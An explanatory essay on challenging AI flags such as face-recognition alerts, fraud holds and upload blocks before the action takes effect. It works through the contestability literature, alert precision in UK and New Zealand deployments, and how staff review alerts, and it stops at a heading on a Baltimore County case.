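# Challenging an AI flag at the moment it is acted on

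## How an AI flag becomes an action, and where a person can object

An AI flag marks a person, a payment or a post as probably meeting some criterion for action. Shops use face recognition at the door to spot people they have banned, banks score transfers for signs of fraud, and video platforms scan uploads for material that breaks their rules. Staff or software then act on the flag, for example by asking a shopper to leave, blocking a transfer or withholding a video. Some flags are wrong, and the usual remedy is an appeal, which begins after the action has taken effect. An appeal may be enough when the harm can be undone, but it can restore a video too late for the people who wanted to watch it, and it does little for a shopper whom a guard has already removed in front of neighbours. An in-the-moment challenge is an objection that can stop, pause or narrow the action before it is complete.

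### From score to action

The system first produces a score, and it raises a flag if the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen. A flag sent to a staff member who may act on it is called an alert. The staff member may review the alert before acting, which is called a staff check, or the software may act by itself.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, state the flagging rule for models that estimate probabilities. The organisation holds recorded information $\tilde{x}$ about a person. A trained model $\hat{p}$ uses it to estimate the probability that she meets the criterion, and the system flags her when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. (Face recognition fits only loosely, since its score measures how alike two images are.) The formula separates three ways a flag can be wrong.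 The record can be false. The model can give the wrong probability for a true record. Or the record and the probability can both be correct, but the person is an exception: of people who truly have a 92% chance of being fraudsters, 8% are honest, and a threshold of 90% flags them all. Choosing $\tau$ means accepting some errors of this kind, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice as an ethical one.

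Three invented cases, with made-up but plausible times, show how the chain runs.

A shopper walks into a supermarket. Two seconds later, a guard's phone shows her face next to a banned shoplifter's. The guard compares the pictures for ten seconds, thinks they match, and asks her to leave. The conversation lasts about a minute.

On Friday evening a man sends £4,000 to a builder who needs it by Tuesday. The bank's software scores the transfer in a fraction of a second, flags it, and puts a hold on it, which blocks the payment temporarily so that staff can examine the flag. They won't do so until Monday.

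A woman uploads a video about a town council vote due at nine the next morning. She has a licence for the song in the background, but the platform's software detects the song and the video never appears.

| Where an objection could enter | Shopper | Payer | Person posting a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | Weeks, if she knew the watchlist held someone who looks like her | Days: he could tell the bank about the builder in advance | Days: she could register her licence with the platform |
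| Between flag and action | Ten seconds, and only the guard can object | None | None |
| While the action is under way | About a minute, face to face | Friday evening to Tuesday | Overnight |
| Later appeal | A reply from head office in three weeks | A reply after the builder has taken another job | A reply in three days, after the vote |

The steps do not always come in the same order. In the shop, a person reviews the flag before anyone acts. The bank and the platform act first and review the flag afterwards, so their customers can object only after the action has started.

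A system's speed does not always determine how long a person has to object. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) lists speed among the limits on contesting a decision, because systems faster than human reaction time, such as trading bots and autonomous weapons, rule out a challenge in real time. That is right where the action is instant and final. But the bank's software is also far faster than any human, and the payer still has four days between the hold and the builder's deadline. An organisation can give people more time by choosing a slower or milder action, without changing the model.

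Having time to object helps only if someone or something in the chain can consider the objection. In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) compare flagging software with police officers, teachers and judges, the "street-level bureaucrats" who turn written policy into decisions about individual people. An official facing an unusual case can rethink the rule's purpose before deciding, while a trained classifier applies the boundary it already has and can change only after feedback, often on a mistake. They give the example of Facebook's nudity ban. After the company exempted breastfeeding, its moderators had to debate whether a photo still counted if the baby wasn't eating or the child was older, whereas a classifier just applies its training to each photo. Alkhatib and Bernstein include payment-fraud flags and YouTube's upload scanning in the same category. The contrast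 has weakened since 2019 because software built on a language model can read an explanation before it acts, though a bank may not let that software release the money.

### Four conditions for a challenge that works

For an objection to work in the moment, four things have to hold:

1. The person knows that a flag is the cause.
2. She can offer evidence that bears on it.
3. The evidence reaches someone able to stop the action.
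4. An answer comes before the harm is done.

Any one of them can fail while the rest hold. Suppose the guard says only that the shop may refuse service to anyone. The shopper has a driving licence in her pocket, and the guard would accept it and has the power to let her stay, but she spends her minute defending her behaviour because she doesn't know that a camera matched her face. Or suppose the bank tells the payer about the flag and has staff on the phone who can release the money at once, but they accept only a yes or no to the question "Did you make this payment?" He did, but they suspect the builder, and he has no way to submit the contract that would settle the matter.

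In another version, the guard tells the shopper about the match, looks at her licence and believes her, but has orders that only head office may override an alert. The woman with the video lacks only time. She gets a clear notice and sends her licence to a reviewer who has the power to restore the video, but she hears back two days after the vote.

What counts as evidence depends on which part of the formula went wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds that, by the organisation's own standards, should overturn a decision. The first is proof that the record is false, if the true record would have led to a different result. The second is "overruling evidence", facts that the system never had as inputs, such as the drafts and version history produced by a student accused of cheating. People can often carry these two kinds in a pocket or on a phone. The third is disagreement among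 equally good models. If 100 models have an equal claim to be right and 30 of them would not have flagged the payment, then at least 30 are wrong about it, whichever answer is true. A customer at a counter can't produce that figure, so the organisation would have to train the extra models and report how they split. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that, for ideal models, taking more evidence into account never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, but the proof does not cover a guard with ten seconds to decide.

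Adding a human reviewer doesn't ensure that the evidence reaches someone able to act on it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the design literature and concluded that a person at the end of the process may be no safeguard if they lack the authority or ability to go beyond what the system supplied. The flagged person may also need help. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) reports interviews about land and housing claims around Chennai and Boston, where no algorithm was involved. Clear information was necessary but not sufficient. Charity workers, lawyers and neighbours did much of the work of contesting, and a flagged shopper at the door has no such helpers with her.

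Timing gets the least attention in the literature. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts failures of contestation into five types: the person gets no reason, gets a reason without evidence, has evidence but no forum, has a forum without standards, or wins and sees no correction. A late answer could perhaps count as the last type, but it needs a different remedy, because the late reviewer was willing to correct the mistake. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for a prompt, impartial second look on defined timelines. But an answer can meet its timeline and still come too late for the person objecting, as when a platform answers within the three days it promised but after the vote.

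### Explanation, recourse and appeal

An explanation gives the person a reason, which helps with the first of the four conditions but may do nothing for the others. In Stewart's example, someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision, but they can't verify the score or produce evidence against it. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, people who never got access to evidence won 1 of 11 resolved cases, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, so it doesn't measure what access would do for everyone else.

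Recourse, in the usual technical sense, means changing something about oneself to get a different result, as when a rejected borrower pays off a debt and applies again. The original decision is assumed to be correct. Contesting a decision starts from the possibility that it may be wrong, which is the right approach to a false alert, meaning an alert about someone who does not meet the criterion. The shopper can't change her face. The payer could split his £4,000 into small transfers that stay under the threshold, but then he would be behaving as a fraudster might. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Alfano, 2023) uses "recourse" more broadly, for any systematic capacity to reverse unfavourable decisions, which would include appeals.

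A later appeal can meet every requirement except timing. It may well be the better procedure in other respects, since the reviewer is calmer and there is time to gather documents. The reason to allow a challenge in the moment is that an appeal comes too late to prevent some harms.

### How scholars define contestability

Scholars call the ability to challenge an algorithmic decision "contestability", but there is no agreed definition of the term. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied responses to Australia's draft AI ethics framework, which called for an efficient process to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Across the 65 submissions that discussed contestability, it found agreement that contestability protects individuals but no consensus on what it is.

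Much of the disagreement is about when the challenge comes. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) treats contesting as the examination of "a decision already taken", so it proposes traceability and formal specifications to check the decision against. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) divides the field into work on expert users, who correct a system as they use it, and work on the people affected, who get the means to appeal. Alfrink and colleagues want AI systems to be open to human intervention throughout their existence. Their review covers earlier proposals for staff to step in before a machine decision takes effect, for public argument over a system during its design, and for a genuine exchange of reasons between the person and the official. But they call the affected person's own request for intervention "necessarily post-hoc", because it responds to a particular decision.

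A person can still act after the decision to prevent the harm, because the harm can come later. The bank decides on Friday and the builder walks away on Tuesday, so the payer has to act between those two days for it to help.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) deliberately define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They call it backward-looking because it concerns a past decision, whereas recourse aims at a future one. They use "revocation" to cover several remedies, including review, correction and a rerun. They also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they require only enough to trigger a review, which means showing a serious possibility of error. This distinction applies very well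 at the shop door, where a driving licence in another name may not prove that the match is false but gives the guard a good reason to wait.

Huang and Grote's account leaves out the interval between decision and harm, so a reversal counts the same however late it comes. It also leaves out the guard, who in a shop is the only person who can stop the action. They assume full automation and say that cases where a human has the final say would need a separate paper. Their definition covers what the affected person has, and leaves the question of who must listen to background conditions. One of their own examples suggests an earlier remedy. A bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong. They observe that explanations are a poor way to discover this error, and that it would be easier for the bank to confirm the record with her. The bank could do that before it refuses.

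### What 21 citizens wanted

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about what people want when an AI system flags them. The 21 participants had rented out their homes to short-term visitors, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read a mock letter from the city where the property stood, accusing them of an illegal holiday rental. The letter mentioned that an AI system had played a part, gave a first warning with a possible penalty of €21,750, and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers based the system on one that Amsterdam had planned but had not deployed by January 2024. The letter was fictional, every participant had a university degree, and six weeks is a long time to have to respond to a flag. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what people want to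 know, and whom they want to talk to, than of how they would manage if they had one minute to object to a guard.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. An information sheet listing weighted features, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, didn't satisfy them. "Don't give me these numbers," said one. They wanted the concrete reason so that they could work out whether they had broken the rule, had a licence that the city had missed, or had never rented the place out. The last of these seemed hardest to prove, and it was the only case in which some began to question the system itself. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no use for an explanation of how the model worked. One plain sentence about the suspicion would therefore probably help a person with seconds to respond more than any technical explanation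 would.

They generally preferred a human reviewer, who could handle unclear cases, and many asked for an independent third party to even out the difference in knowledge. They also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job. A few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

Two participants wanted flags to be challenged before the city sends a letter. One wanted the city's employees to challenge the AI's output themselves. The other wanted "to be heard before being given a warning" and proposed that the city first contact the flagged person, give its reasons, and discuss them with the person to rule out a false alert. If the flag was wrong, a reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again. This procedure would meet all four conditions, but it would require a conversation for every flag, and Yurrita and colleagues doubt that public agencies have the capacity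 for what their participants asked. How much of that effort would be worthwhile depends on how often the flags are wrong.

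## How likely a flag is to be wrong, and when checking first pays

In a trial of face recognition cameras in New Zealand supermarkets, about one face scan in 423,000 produced an alert that staff did not confirm. These unconfirmed alerts made up 31% of all alerts. Police forces and shops tend to publish errors as a share of all faces scanned, which helps people judge their risk of being wrongly flagged if they walk past a camera. For a guard who has just received an alert, and for the shopper it flags, the relevant figure is precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

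### Working out precision

Suppose $N$ people walk past a camera and a share $\pi$ of them are really on the watchlist. The system detects a share $d$ of those people, so it raises $N\pi d$ correct alerts. It also raises an alert for a share $f$ of everyone else (the false-positive rate), which adds $N(1-\pi)f$ false alerts. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

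$$p = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The size of the crowd cancels out, so the chance that a flag is wrong depends on how $f$ compares with $\pi$. Both are tiny. If only 0.01% of the crowd is on the list, even an error rate of 0.01% will make false alerts about as common as correct ones.

The best laboratory figures for $d$ and $f$ come from the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that police use in London and South Wales. About 400 volunteers and hired extras walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff, wearing barcoded badges that identified them. The researchers ran the video against pictures of 178,000 other people. At the software's default threshold of 0.60, 12 of about 4,000 walks (0.30%) produced a false match. Real watchlists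 are much shorter, so there are fewer chances of a false match. Mansfield therefore scaled the rate down in proportion, to 0.017% for a list of 10,000 (about 1 in 6,000) and 0.002% for a list of 1,000. The detection rate was 89%.

Now take 100,000 passers-by, 20 of them on the list, and round detection up to 90%.

| Watchlist size | Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
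|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

With the longer list, an alert is right only slightly more than half the time, even though the software is wrong about only one unlisted person in 6,000. Precision is much higher with the shorter list in the second row, but only because that list still contains the same 20 people. If the police had cut the list at random, they would have removed about 18 of the 20, and precision would be back to roughly half. A shorter list helps if the police keep the people who are likely to pass that camera.

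When nobody on the list is present, every alert is false, however good the software is. The officer can't tell from the screen when this is the case.

British police guidance sets a looser standard than either laboratory rate. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a rival system, the guidance suggests a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 for most uses. A system at that limit would raise 100 false alerts and 18 correct ones in the example, a precision of 15%. The rival system did much better, with 89% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.017% on a list of 18,000.

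### London's threshold

An operator can lower $f$ by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. London's Metropolitan Police raised its threshold twice in 2024. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the force's face recognition policy, records that the threshold was 0.6 from January 2020 to June 2024 and 0.62 for about two weeks in July 2024, and has been 0.64 since 25 July 2024.

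In Mansfield's test, with the same camera settings, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 cut the false matches from ten to none and the detection rate from 85% to 79%. But 4,000 walks are too few to show that the false match rate is zero. Mansfield puts the rate for a list of 10,000 only at "less than 0.004%", which over three million faces would allow for more than 120 false alerts.

The street figures are more informative. From January to 10 September 2024, when the force mostly used the old threshold, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. From then until the end of the year, it recorded 453 alerts and counted none as false. It counted 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. The higher threshold probably explains much of the improvement, but the force also moves its cameras and rebuilds its watchlists, so the improvement can't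 all be attributed to the threshold.

### Alerts on the street and in shops

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the force counted ten false alerts. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives the total number of alerts, 2,077, which is needed to calculate precision.

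| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Counted false or not confirmed | Per face scanned | Precision on these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 99.5% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 0% |
| Western Australia Police, June to Oct 2026 | about 1.38 million | not published | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | unknown |
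| New Zealand supermarkets, Feb to Sept 2024 | 225,972,004 | 1,742 | 534 | 1 in 423,000 | 69% |

The London and New Zealand figures show why the denominator matters. The New Zealand supermarkets had a lower error rate per face than the London police but far lower precision, mainly because so few of the faces they scanned belonged to anyone on the list. Supermarket staff confirmed one match for every 187,000 scans, while London police counted one correct alert for every 1,500. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, which published the supermarket figures, notes that they include repeated scans of the same shoppers, which inflates the denominator.

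London's result is also much better than the 51% in the worked example, partly because of the threshold and partly the crowd. If the cameras found 79% of the listed people, as in the laboratory, then about one passer-by in 1,200 was on the list, compared with one in 5,000 in the example. The force mostly sends its cameras to high-crime areas. With the same crowd but the laboratory's error rate of 0.017%, the system would have raised about 535 false alerts, and its precision would have been 79%.

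The railway pilot shows how little these results carry over to a new place. The British Transport Police began scanning passengers at London stations in February 2026, using the NEC software that the National Physical Laboratory had tested. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, 330,000 faces would have produced over 200 correct alerts. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reported none in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By late September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). One alert is far too few to estimate precision from, but an officer who trusted it because of the 99.5% recorded elsewhere in the city would have been wrong. Precision depends on where the camera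 is and which watchlist it uses, so no supplier can promise it in advance.

Police in Western Australia have given the number of false alerts but not the total number of alerts. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, repeats the police figures of nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 93% of alerts were correct. The share could be much higher, because many correct alerts don't lead to an arrest.

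These systems have clearly improved. In Britain as a whole, false alerts outnumbered correct ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but the reverse has been true every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. Anyone who judges a London alert today by the old figures will be too suspicious of it. London's figures are also a poor guide to supermarket alerts, which deserve less trust.

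### What "confirmed" and "counted false" mean

All of these precision figures depend on someone's judgement about who was in front of the camera. Mansfield knew who the people wearing badges were, but had no way to confirm the identity of ordinary passers-by who matched a picture, and so discarded those matches. A police force can't discard such matches and has to classify every alert.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment from 6 January to 16 October, has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts, and for confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts. Its rows add up to about 2,880 alerts, of which the force counted 17 as false, so precision would be 99.4%. Another 49 are "true unconfirmed". The column for unconfirmed false alerts contains only zeros, so the force counted every unconfirmed alert as correct. The log also has arithmetical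 errors, and at least 13 alerts appear in no column. If all these doubtful alerts were wrong, precision was still high, at about 97%, but the share of errors was more than four times the official one.

The New Zealand figure could overstate or understate how often alerts were right. "Confirmed" means that staff accepted the match, and staff can accept a wrong one. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that misidentification harmed two people during the trial, after which the company raised its match threshold from 90% to 92.5% and tightened its rules for checking alerts. Staff may also have failed to confirm some correct matches, perhaps because the picture was poor. So 69% is a reasonable estimate of how often staff confirmed an alert, but a less reliable estimate of how often the alert was right.

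Even a correct match may not justify action. London police made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. Most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, as a Big Brother Watch officer pointed out in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Some were on the list so that officers could check whether they were complying with court conditions. The counts therefore cover mistakes about identity, and would not include a man who was correctly recognised but whose name should have come off the list last month.

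### A rule for when to check first

Whether to check an alert before acting on it depends on what the check prevents and what it costs. As an illustration, an organisation could check first when

$$(1-p)\,rH > pD + c$$

Here $p$ is precision, $r$ is the share of errors that the check catches, $H$ is the harm of acting against the wrong person, $D$ is the harm of acting late against the right one, and $c$ is the staff time the check takes. The left side is the average harm per alert that checking prevents. The right side is the burden that checking adds, which combines the harm from delaying action on correct alerts with the staff time spent on every alert.

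As an example with invented values, suppose the delay causes 1 unit of harm, and the check causes 0.1 units and catches 80% of errors.

At the supermarkets' precision of 0.69, the left side is 0.31 × 0.8 × $H$, or 0.248$H$, and the right side is 0.69 + 0.1, or 0.79. Checking is worthwhile if $H$ is more than 3.2, meaning that wrongly throwing out a shopper is more than about three times as bad as reaching a real offender late. At London's precision of 0.995, the left side is 0.004$H$ and the right side is 1.095, so $H$ would have to be more than 274. If the check caught only 40% of errors, both thresholds for $H$ would double.

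High precision like London's is a reason to skip slow checks but very little reason to skip fast ones, because $D$ and $c$ depend on how long the check takes. A guard who compares two pictures for ten seconds delays almost nothing, and ten seconds for each of London's 2,077 alerts comes to less than six hours of work in a year. If a quick look reduces $D$ and $c$ to a hundredth of the values above and still catches 80% of the errors, it is worth doing at London's precision whenever $H$ is more than 2.7.

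The rule assumes that the check never rejects a correct alert. It also leaves out any delay to a wrongly flagged person. That is fair in a shop, where she doesn't notice the guard looking at his phone, but not at a bank that holds her money while it checks. Finally, the rule uses one average $p$ for every alert, although an alert with a score just above the threshold is presumably more likely to be wrong than one with a very high score. Software that turned scores into reliable probabilities would allow a separate decision for each alert.

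Nobody knows $p$ in a new deployment. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months with no false positives. A system whose alerts are wrong 5% of the time would have about a 4% chance of producing 61 correct alerts in a row, so a precision of 95% is only just implausible. At that precision, with the first set of invented values, $H$ would need to exceed 26, a tenth of the figure for London. Until an operator has hundreds of alerts from its own site, it should probably assume a low $p$ and check.

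### Adding up harms to different people

A deeper objection is that the rule adds together harms to different people. At a precision of 99.5%, one alert in 200 is wrong. Under the rule, 199 short delays can outweigh the public removal of one innocent person, even though each delay is far less bad than the removal. Someone who rejects adding harms in this way would compare her loss with each other person's loss separately. On that view, an organisation should check first whenever wrongful removal is clearly worse than a delay, and precision hardly matters.

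English judges have similarly refused to add up small harms across many people, though their refusal favoured the police. Holgate and Farbey cite an earlier Court of Appeal ruling about face recognition in South Wales. The court held that being scanned had a negligible impact on a passer-by whom nobody stopped, and that this impact did not gain weight because many other people shared it. It called this a matter of judgment, not multiplication. The court was not discussing how to check alerts, but on the same reasoning it is hard to see why thousands of trivial delays from checking should add up to a reason for stopping the wrong man.

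The risk of a false alert is not the same for everyone who walks past the camera. This defeats the argument that no sum across people is needed because each person runs the same tiny risk, gets the same benefit from quick policing, and so could accept the rule for their own sake. All 12 of the false matches in Mansfield's test at 0.60 came from seven of the roughly 400 participants. When Mansfield lowered the threshold to 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 people, of whom 22 were Black and three were white, although white participants made 45% of the walks. At 0.60 and above there were too few errors to show a significant difference between groups. The BBC reports that eight of the ten people behind London's false alerts in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases can't settle the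 question, but they lean the same way as the laboratory results at lower thresholds. A man who happens to look like someone on the list may set off an alert every time he goes to the station, so he has little reason to accept a rule because it works well for the average passenger.

But refusing to calculate at all goes too far, because it would justify spending an hour investigating every alert, using staff whom other people need. $D$ is also not always small. A delay may let a violent man reach the woman whom a court order is meant to protect, and then there is a serious harm to one person on each side. In that case, the decision has to take into account how likely the alert is to be right. The objection does give a good reason to spend a few seconds checking before confronting anyone over an alert, regardless of precision, unless even that delay would be dangerous. The rule is better suited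 to deciding how much longer to check.

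## Checks by staff before anyone is approached

A passer-by usually learns of a flag only when someone approaches her. Until then, only the member of staff who received the alert can object to it, so the staff check is in effect a challenge made on her behalf. The staff member typically has only two photographs and a note about why the police or the shop want the person in one of them, and lacks facts she could supply, such as her name or whether she has a sister who looks like her.

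A careful reviewer comparing the two photographs will probably notice if the software has matched people with different noses, but may well accept a close lookalike. The photographs also can't show that someone's name should have been removed from the list.

### What a London officer sees and decides

For the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, the correspondent Sonja Jessup let the Metropolitan Police add her photograph to a list used in Walthamstow. Before she had reached the police van or noticed the warning sign, officers' handsets bleeped and showed her passport-style picture beside a frame from the camera. The same images appeared on screens inside the van. The software had scored the match at 0.7, above the threshold of 0.64.

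Holgate and Farbey write that, under the force's policy, specially trained "engagement officers" should then look at the images and decide whether the match is viable and whether to act on it, a step that police call adjudication. An operator watches the live video and supports them. The officers must consider whether "Subject, System, or Environmental Factors" helped to produce the alert. A hat or ten years of ageing would presumably count as a subject factor, low sun as an environmental one, and a known weakness in the software as a system one. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) contains a similar list, and reviewers there must also record their decision in the software.

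The London policy is less clear about what an officer should do when in doubt. Under the policy, it "must not be an automatic consequence" of an alert that officers engage with the person, but the next sentence sets out a "general expectation" that they will, subject to the check and an assessment of risk. The two sentences are compatible, because an officer who thinks the match is wrong can decline to act. But if she looks at the pictures and can't decide, the first sentence is a reason to let the man pass and the second is a reason to go over and ask him who he is. Since nearly all London alerts are correct, asking will usually lead her to the right person, but when the alert is wrong, an innocent man has to clear up her doubt by answering her questions.

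Superintendent Sarah Jackson told the BBC that officers should approach the people the cameras pick out, "talk to them and ascertain if the cameras are correct". Other forces differ on whether the check ends before the conversation or includes it. Essex Police define adjudication as an assessment "to engage and further confirm identification", which seems to imply an encounter. Surrey Police's *Policy for the overt deployment of live facial recognition technology* gives the purpose of adjudication as "to decide whether to engage further". British Transport Police rule out any action based on an alert alone, but their officers are to base the decision partly on their interaction with the person, which happens after the approach. The government's guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes a simpler check, in which an officer compares two images and decides whether they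 match.

There is a good argument for questioning the person, because a conversation produces evidence that no photograph contains, and sometimes only that evidence can settle who they are. In February 2024, under an earlier version of the policy, the software matched a community worker named Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, whom a court wanted for breach of bail. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted he was the man on the list but questioned him anyway. They probably could not have told the brothers apart by studying the pictures for longer.

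But being stopped in public is one of the harms the check is meant to prevent. Christina Adejumo, a Walthamstow resident who had just seen police handcuff a man in the market, thought the cameras were a good idea but worried about mistakes. She told the BBC that the police can apologise to the wrong man, but "the embarrassment of what happened that day cannot be taken away". If officers treat the conversation as part of the check, they should at least reserve it for cases where the pictures leave real doubt, and let people go when the pictures clearly differ.

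The policy is much firmer about arrest. An alert alone should not be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries first. If a person won't cooperate and an officer honestly believes he must use his powers before he can check, he may do so and review the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. The check then comes after the action, as it does when the bank blocks a payment. Someone who knows he is innocent may be the least willing to cooperate, so the exception could apply to the very people the check should protect.

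### How many false alerts the check stopped

The Metropolitan Police says its false alerts flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. It says officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Holgate and Farbey count 12 false alerts up to 10 October 2025, four of which led to no engagement.

These are probably the same four people, since the two periods largely overlap. If so, the two extra false alerts in the court's count both ended in an encounter. The only false alert in a later Croydon trial, in which over 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras, also ended in one. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the Metropolitan Police says the interaction was brief and the person then went on their way.

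On these figures the check catches about 40% of errors at best, though with only ten cases, the data would fit a true rate anywhere between roughly 17% and 69%. "Not stopped" also doesn't necessarily mean that an officer rejected the match, because the person may have disappeared into the crowd or every officer may have been busy. And when nobody speaks to the person, someone has to judge from the pictures whether the alert was false. If an officer wrongly dismissed a correct match, a wanted person would be let go, and the statistics could count the case as a false alert that the check caught.

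A quick look can be justified even with a 40% catch rate. With the invented values used earlier and London's precision, a look that takes almost no time is worthwhile if wrongly stopping someone is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a long delay in reaching the right person. Many people would agree that a wrongful public stop by police is that bad, though perhaps not a polite one-minute question.

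Officers hardly ever see an error, which is one likely reason for the low rate. Jacques counts 203 deployments in the year, which means about ten alerts per deployment and one false alert every twenty deployments. An officer who accepted every match without looking would be right 99.5% of the time and would get almost no feedback on their skill at rejecting matches. Experiments have often found that people defer to software in such conditions.

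Airport security has a similar problem because real weapons are rare in luggage. Operators insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A police force could plant false matches in the same way, provided it told officers the truth before they approached anyone. Two hundred planted alerts would also measure the share of false matches that officers catch to within about seven percentage points. Getting the same precision from real errors would take two decades at ten errors a year.

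Staff had far more errors to catch when the software was worse. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, observed six of the force's trial deployments in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 42 alerts. Reviewers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd, stopped the other 22, and found that 14 were the wrong person. Even if every rejection was correct, the reviewers caught only 16 of the 30 known errors, a little over half.

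That is not clearly better or worse than the recent rate. Mistaken stops have become rarer since then mainly because of changes to the software and its threshold. Nearly two in three stops in those trials were mistakes, compared with six mistaken stops in the year to September 2025. Fussey and Murray also noticed a presumption in favour of intervening once an alert appeared. The "general expectation" in the current policy looks like much the same presumption in writing, though it is easier to defend now that the alerts are much more accurate.

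The College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, requires trained staff to review alerts. It also requires each force's chief officers to write their own procedures for what happens next and for having enough people to respond. The guidance extends the police's equality duty to the officer who makes the decision. This matters because a reviewer who finds it harder to tell Black faces apart would add human errors to any the software makes.

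### Two reviewers in New Zealand

In the New Zealand supermarket trial, two trained staff members had to verify each match before anyone approached the shopper. (The EU's AI Act has a similar two-person rule for some uses of biometric identification.) The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner found that the trial was highly intrusive, because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level and the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The commissioner wanted further improvements before the company made the system permanent or used it in more shops.

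The rule was practical because alerts were rare, averaging about one every three days at each of the 25 supermarkets. Staff still wrongly approached nine people and asked two of them to leave. The company, Foodstuffs North Island, blamed human error for the best-known case, in Rotorua.

If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong, and those nine cases were the only errors that got through, the supermarket staff caught more than 98% of false alerts, compared with 40% in London. This comparison overstates the difference, because some of the 534 were probably correct matches, and some shoppers whom staff wrongly approached may never have complained. The two groups of reviewers also faced different errors. A low threshold lets through many bad matches that almost anyone would reject at a glance. London's higher threshold had already removed most of those, so the few false alerts that reached its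 officers were more likely to show people who looked alike.

Now that the company has raised the threshold in response to these mistakes, staff may catch a smaller percentage of the software's errors, because it sends them fewer of the easy ones. This could happen even as fewer innocent shoppers are approached, so the number of people wrongly approached is a better measure of the whole procedure than the percentage of errors that staff catch.

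How much a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one makes mistakes. Suppose that one false alert in ten shows a lookalike whom anybody would accept, and that each reviewer carelessly misses a tenth of the rest. One reviewer then misses 19% of the false alerts. If two reviewers must both accept a match, they miss about 11%, because the second catches 90% of the first's careless mistakes but none of the lookalikes. Without the lookalikes, the second reviewer would have cut the misses from 10% to 1%. Requiring both to agree also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, nearly 10% are lost.

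All of this assumes that the second reviewer forms an independent view. Someone who hears a colleague say "that's him" before seeing the pictures probably adds much less. For lookalikes, a different kind of evidence would help more than another reviewer. If a note says the banned man has a neck tattoo, staff could quickly rule out a lookalike without one, even if five reviewers might have mistaken the two faces.

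### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

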